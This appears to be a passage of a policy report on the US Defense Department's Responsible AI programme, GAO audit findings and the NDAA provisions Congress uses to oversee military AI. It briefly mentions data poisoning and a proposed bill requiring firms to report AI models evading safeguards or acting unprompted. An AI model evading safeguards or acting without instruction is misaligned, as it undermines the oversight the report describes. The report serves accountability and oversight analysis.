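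The Air Force respondent had trouble with suppliers whose proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This is a direct obstacle to the "traceable" principle. The Air Force can test how such a model behaves, but if the model makes a strange mistake, investigators may be unable to check whether the training data caused it. The January 2026 strategy will probably make the problem more common, because it calls for rapid use of the latest commercial models. Better contract terms could help, though suppliers may refuse to disclose what they regard as trade secrets.

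Officials also told GAO that more access to people who know the department's guidelines would help them use AI responsibly. The Responsible AI Division is supposed to help with this.

### Was it neglect?

GAO recommended to the Secretary of Defense that the CDAO issue a charter for the Working Council, setting out roles, responsibilities and how often it meets, and address the Responsible AI Division's workforce needs. DOD concurred with both recommendations. A GAO representative told NPR that DOD had carried out neither by October 22, 2026, eight days after publication. That is too soon to judge, but the Pentagon did not answer when NPR asked when it planned to act, and GAO's public record gives no completion date.

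DOD agreed to address the division's workforce needs, although its officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies. DOD could be planning to wait for the restructuring to end, borrow staff from elsewhere, or decide that the division needs fewer than 10 people. The last option might satisfy the wording of the recommendation without giving any project team more help.

Neglect is a plausible explanation. Most of the division's 10 posts were still empty about three years after DOD authorised them, and 10 is a tiny number for a department of this size. Holding a meeting takes little effort. Secretary Pete Hegseth also complained in a January 2026 speech about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", which would not have given officials a reason to hurry to staff a division and charter a committee.

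DOD has a decent case. The tenets come from a memorandum rather than a formal DOD instruction, as Czyz pointed out, so officials who had not yet applied them were not necessarily breaking a rule. All ten components had done something about governance. The staff who failed to convene the council were busy with related work. Some of the 29 unfinished tasks, which DOD wrote in 2022, may no longer be worth doing, but if so, the department ought to cancel or replace them openly.

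Some of the programme's problems predate the present leadership. The council stopped meeting in late 2024, before the change of administration, and resumed in the same month as the realignment. The charter that the inspector general was waiting for was already two years late under the previous leadership. The programme seems to have been weak under both, though only the current leaders have argued that caution is the bigger danger.

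Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that Responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI", since thorough testing helps operators understand what a system can and can't do. Commanders who want AI quickly also want it to identify vehicles correctly. Supporters of the new strategy could argue that losing a small, slow programme matters little if it mainly produces paperwork, but that argument would be stronger if DOD had other evidence that its systems work.

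"Neglect" describes the staffing better than the council's lapse in meetings. A busy team can stop meeting for some months without anyone deciding that the meetings don't matter, but leaving seven of 10 posts empty, and telling auditors that this is unlikely to change soon, is closer to a decision.

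## What Congress has ordered, funded and asked

GAO can't force DOD to fill the Responsible AI Division's vacant posts, but Congress can, and the NDAA gives it a chance to do so every year. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act alone. Many of them promote faster adoption. Those that concern oversight mostly require DOD to write a policy, form a committee or report back, with little consequence if it is late.

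### From questions to withheld money

A question at a hearing is the weakest tool Congress has, because officials must answer in public but can answer vaguely and change nothing. Oliverio reported that Rep. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, raised a concern about accountability at a House hearing on the Pentagon's AI posture in May 2025. The Responsible AI Working Council had not met for months by then. It met again in August, but DOD also reorganised CDAO that month, so the hearing may have been unrelated.

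In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Secretary Hegseth to request a staff briefing within 60 days on a new AI committee that Congress had ordered. One senator's letter has no legal force, but Basumallik and colleagues argue that sustained interest from even a few members can keep a subject on DOD's long list of priorities.

Congress has also repeatedly used legislation to require briefings and reports related to Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2024 NDAA requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The fiscal 2025 act added annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that DOD approves and deploys. Under section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act, DOD must now also notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The Deputy Secretary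 can still approve a waiver for urgent military need. Section 1061 does not require a second notice if a waiver outlasts its expected duration.

A duty is stronger when it falls on a named official, because lawmakers know whom to blame. Its strength also depends on the wording. The fiscal 2019 act gave DOD's senior AI official a list of duties to perform "to the degree practicable", but Congress deleted those words two years later.

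Congress's strongest tool is its control of funding. According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 1509 of the fiscal 2026 act limits funds for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control until the Secretary provides a framework for guiding investments and measuring progress. The program is DOD's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the military services. CDAO has no similar framework for Responsible AI, since it lacks metrics for carrying it out.

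Section 1509 puts pressure on DOD because the department's leaders want the command-and-control programme. Withholding the Responsible AI Division's budget would mainly hurt its three staff. Congress would have more leverage if it withheld, say, 10% of the money for an AI project those leaders favour until the CDAO issued a charter for the Working Council.

Congress can also protect an official's authority by restricting how DOD spends money. Section 1508 bars DOD from using funds to modify the authorities of the commander of US Cyber Command. Congress passed it four months after DOD moved the CDAO down a level, but left that move in place.

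### The orders of 2018 to 2024

Section 238 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA is the foundation for most of what followed. It gave the Secretary a year to designate a senior official to coordinate AI work, who would then develop a strategic plan for adopting the technology, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech (2018). The defence think tank CNAS (2018) reported that the section also called for ethical and legal policies on AI. Congress had thus asked for something like the AI Ethical Principles about 18 months before DOD adopted them. At a House hearing soon afterwards, a lawmaker said the committee aimed to help DOD "oversee, accelerate, and integrate" AI. Since then, Congress has made the same officials responsible for both speeding up AI and supervising it.

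Congress went further in the fiscal 2021 act, whose text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021). Section 232 required the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, or of any successor, to report to the Deputy Secretary "without intervening authority". The requirement lasted only two years unless the Deputy Secretary chose to continue it. Those two years had long passed when Feinberg moved the CDAO under Research and Engineering in August 2025.

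Section 232 also required the Secretary to assign officials roles and responsibilities for AI, from research and testing to purchasing and operational use. GAO made a very similar recommendation in 2022. Congress set no deadline for assigning these roles, and DOD's target for the directive on them is April 2027, more than six years after Congress passed section 232.

Section 235 of the same act gave the Secretary 180 days, until June 30, 2021, to assess whether DOD had the ability, resources and expertise to ensure that the AI it bought was "ethically and responsibly developed". The assessment had to cover whether staff with ethical, legal and technical knowledge held the relevant posts, and whether purchasing procedures encouraged or required officials to consult them. The Secretary then had to brief the defence committees on any deficiencies and the resources needed to fix them.

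These were good questions, but section 235 did not require DOD to fix anything. DOD could have told the committees that it had no qualified staff and still complied in full. The briefing was due 30 days after the Secretary completed the assessment, so a late assessment would have pushed back the briefing's due date. In June 2023, two years after the assessment deadline, GAO found that DOD still had no department-wide guidance on buying AI.

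The next two acts added less on ethics. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* covers the fiscal 2022 provisions on a review of AI uses, performance metrics and digital talent. The fiscal 2023 act treated civilian and military agencies differently. In a summary by Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, the civilian measures included ones on risks to privacy and civil rights and on inventories of AI use cases, while the defence measures were mostly about integrating AI into intelligence and cyber operations.

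Congress returned to oversight in the fiscal 2024 act, ordering a CDAO Governing Council to oversee policy and ensure the responsible and ethical use of data and AI, according to AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle C* (2023). This body is separate from the Responsible AI Working Council, which has no comparable basis in law and stopped meeting within about a year.

Section 1544 of that act gave DOD 120 days, until April 2024, to issue guidance on its plans for adopting AI and on how it would monitor accountability, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill*. The section also required an assessment of technical workforce needs. GAO noted that CDAO shared guidance in March 2024 for carrying out its 2023 strategy. That guidance may have covered part of the requirement. But DOD still can't say who belongs to its AI workforce,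 so any assessment of its needs would have been rough.

### Section 1533

The most important order for Responsible AI is section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, enacted on December 18, 2025. It requires a team led by the CDAO to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models DOD uses. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating future models and set up a process for components to submit use cases for review and approval. Auditors have lacked a reliable list of systems, and that process could eventually provide one.

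The framework must include "compliance with ethical principles regarding the use of artificial intelligence models", according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The Congressional Research Service describes these as DOD's own principles, which is the natural reading, but section 1533 does not name the five principles of 2020. A Secretary who adopted different principles could plausibly argue that those satisfy the requirement.

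The framework would still cover much of the "traceable" and "reliable" principles, because it must separately address documentation, testing, performance standards and periods for validating models. Unintended bias and the ability to switch a system off are not mentioned separately, so their inclusion depends on the ethics clause or on the team choosing to add them.

The team's membership could also cause trouble. It must include a representative of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is now the CDAO's superior, so the CDAO may find it hard to lead the team towards rules that the Under Secretary dislikes. Technology and purchasing officials from across the department also have seats. The list does not name the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent weapons tester, though the Secretary can add other members. Section 1533 provides no money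 or staff for the team.

The table shows the dates for section 1533 and three other oversight provisions in the same act.

| Requirement | Who must act | Deadline | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the assessment team (section 1533) | Secretary | June 1, 2026 | Briefing within 30 days of completion |
| Designate organisations to lead on particular uses of AI (section 1533) | Secretary | January 1, 2027 | Briefing within 30 days of completion |
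| Finish the framework (section 1533) | CDAO's team | June 1, 2027 | Briefing within 30 days of completion |
| Assess all major AI systems (section 1533) | Secretary | January 1, 2028 | Briefing within 30 days of completion |
| Report on advanced AI (section 1535) | Deputy Secretary | January 31, 2027 | Written report |
| Develop security requirements for AI contractors (section 1513) | DOD | June 16, 2026, for an update | Status update |
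| Disclose waivers of Directive 3000.09 (section 1061) | DOD | 30 days after each waiver | Written notice |

It is unclear whether DOD set up the section 1533 team on time. If it did, the first briefing was due by July 1, 2026, but DOD does not have to announce the team's creation or the briefing publicly. The other deadlines are still ahead. As with section 235 in 2021, DOD owes a briefing only after it completes a step, and section 1533 sets no penalty for missing a date. If DOD misses a deadline, it therefore does not have to report anything unless a member of Congress asks.

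The deadlines are also generous. Basumallik and colleagues point out that AI companies release new frontier models many times a year, while DOD has until 2028 to assess its major systems. They also criticise Congress for not defining terms such as "governance structures", which will make it hard to judge whether the team has done its job.

Another problem is the definition of a major system, which must have at least 500 DOD users a year and be connected to an important information system. Suppose 60 analysts use a program to identify vehicles for possible strikes, while 20,000 staff use a chatbot on an important network to look up personnel rules. The law would require an assessment of the chatbot but not of the targeting program. Basumallik and colleagues likewise worry that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. DOD could apply the framework to such systems voluntarily, and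 Congress could ask whether it intends to.

### The other fiscal 2026 provisions

Section 1535 requires a steering committee on AI more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at any task. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, co-chair it. The committee's strategy must consider whether humans could override such systems through technical or other controls, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*.

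The committee's members are senior enough to settle disputes between components, unlike those of the colonel-level Working Council. But they are busy, and Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget. The law requires only one meeting every three months, so the committee may meet three or four times before its report is due. DOD had until April 1, 2026 to create the committee. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that it had, though DOD did not have to report doing so. The committee continues until the end of 2027 but has nothing further to deliver after its report.

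Section 1512 requires a cybersecurity and governance policy for all of DOD's AI, covering risks such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Section 1513 extends security requirements to contractors and tells DOD to weigh the benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. These measures would help keep an enemy from tampering with a vehicle-recognition program, but they would not show whether the program works in a city it was not trained for.

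### The fiscal 2027 bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 NDAA on June 4, 2026, after heated debates about the Iran war and Pentagon purchasing (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Congress had not enacted a final text by early December.

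Both committees' versions would put parts of DOD's autonomous weapons policy into law. The House version gives DOD a year to update the policy and requires procedures for identifying which commander or operator authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. These procedures would give auditors something to check under the "responsible" principle. The Senate version is much more detailed and uses the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not make clear whether DOD could still grant waivers. Other provisions cover reporting of AI incidents within DOD, competition in AI purchasing and wider use of AI agents.

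In the House, Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed naming the CDAO in section 238 as the leader of DOD's AI coordination, which would make it harder for a Secretary to give the job to someone else. According to the House Armed Services Committee, a House subcommittee proposed a central repository of test facilities and regional test hubs. Having more places to test would make any testing requirement easier to meet.

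*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported in October that Senators Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed a separate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue reporting rules for companies with DOD AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to further conditions.

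The companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and any "concerning" behaviour, such as evading safeguards or acting without a prompt. They would also have to report national security incidents within 72 hours and serious vulnerabilities within seven days, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. These requirements could ease the Air Force's difficulty with opaque commercial models. However, the bill focuses on security, and even a secure model can make errors, such as misidentifying what is in a photograph.

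In October 2026, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering DOD to carry out earlier recommendations on the AI workforce and collaboration, Bot Mutiny reported. Both committees had written their NDAA texts before the audit came out, so negotiators would have to add the order late or leave it for another year.

If Congress acted on collaboration, it would partly be repeating its 2021 order to assign roles. It would be more likely to succeed this time if it named the CDAO, set a deadline and required a briefing on that date even if DOD had not finished.

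Funding is also unsettled. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, but in mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee's defence spending bill (2026) was still a draft awaiting committee debate.

### Would binding limits slow DOD down?

Supporters of stronger rules think DOD is adopting AI faster than it is putting safeguards in place. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails" and that the consequences could be catastrophic. ARI, an advocacy group, considers section 1533 a durable basis for responsible AI. ARI lobbied for the section and so has an interest in praising it, but it is right that a statute is harder to discard than a memorandum.

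DOD's leaders take the opposing view that delay is the greater danger, most clearly in the January 2026 strategy. They also have a legitimate complaint about paperwork. The number of reports DOD must produce rose from just over 500 in 2000 to more than 1,400 by 2020, according to GAO figures cited in ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. Identifying a reporting requirement and assigning it to the right team could take three to six months. A similar delay would use up more than half of the roughly five and a half months that section 1533 gave DOD to set up the assessment team. The Pentagon has started using AI to draft reports to Congress, but it is unclear how staff check them for accuracy.

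Rigid rules are also risky because AI changes quickly. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress does put a detailed weapons policy into law, it consider having the policy expire after a year or two so that lawmakers have to revisit it. They still want Congress to press DOD on the requirements it has already set.

The complaint about paperwork is a stronger argument against more reports than against conditions on funding. A charter for the Working Council might take a few pages, and Congress could withhold funds until it received a signed copy, without requiring another annual report. But DOD could meet that condition and still neglect the council. Congress would learn more by tying a funding limit to test results from systems in use, though testing takes time and troops might have to wait longer for a tool that works.
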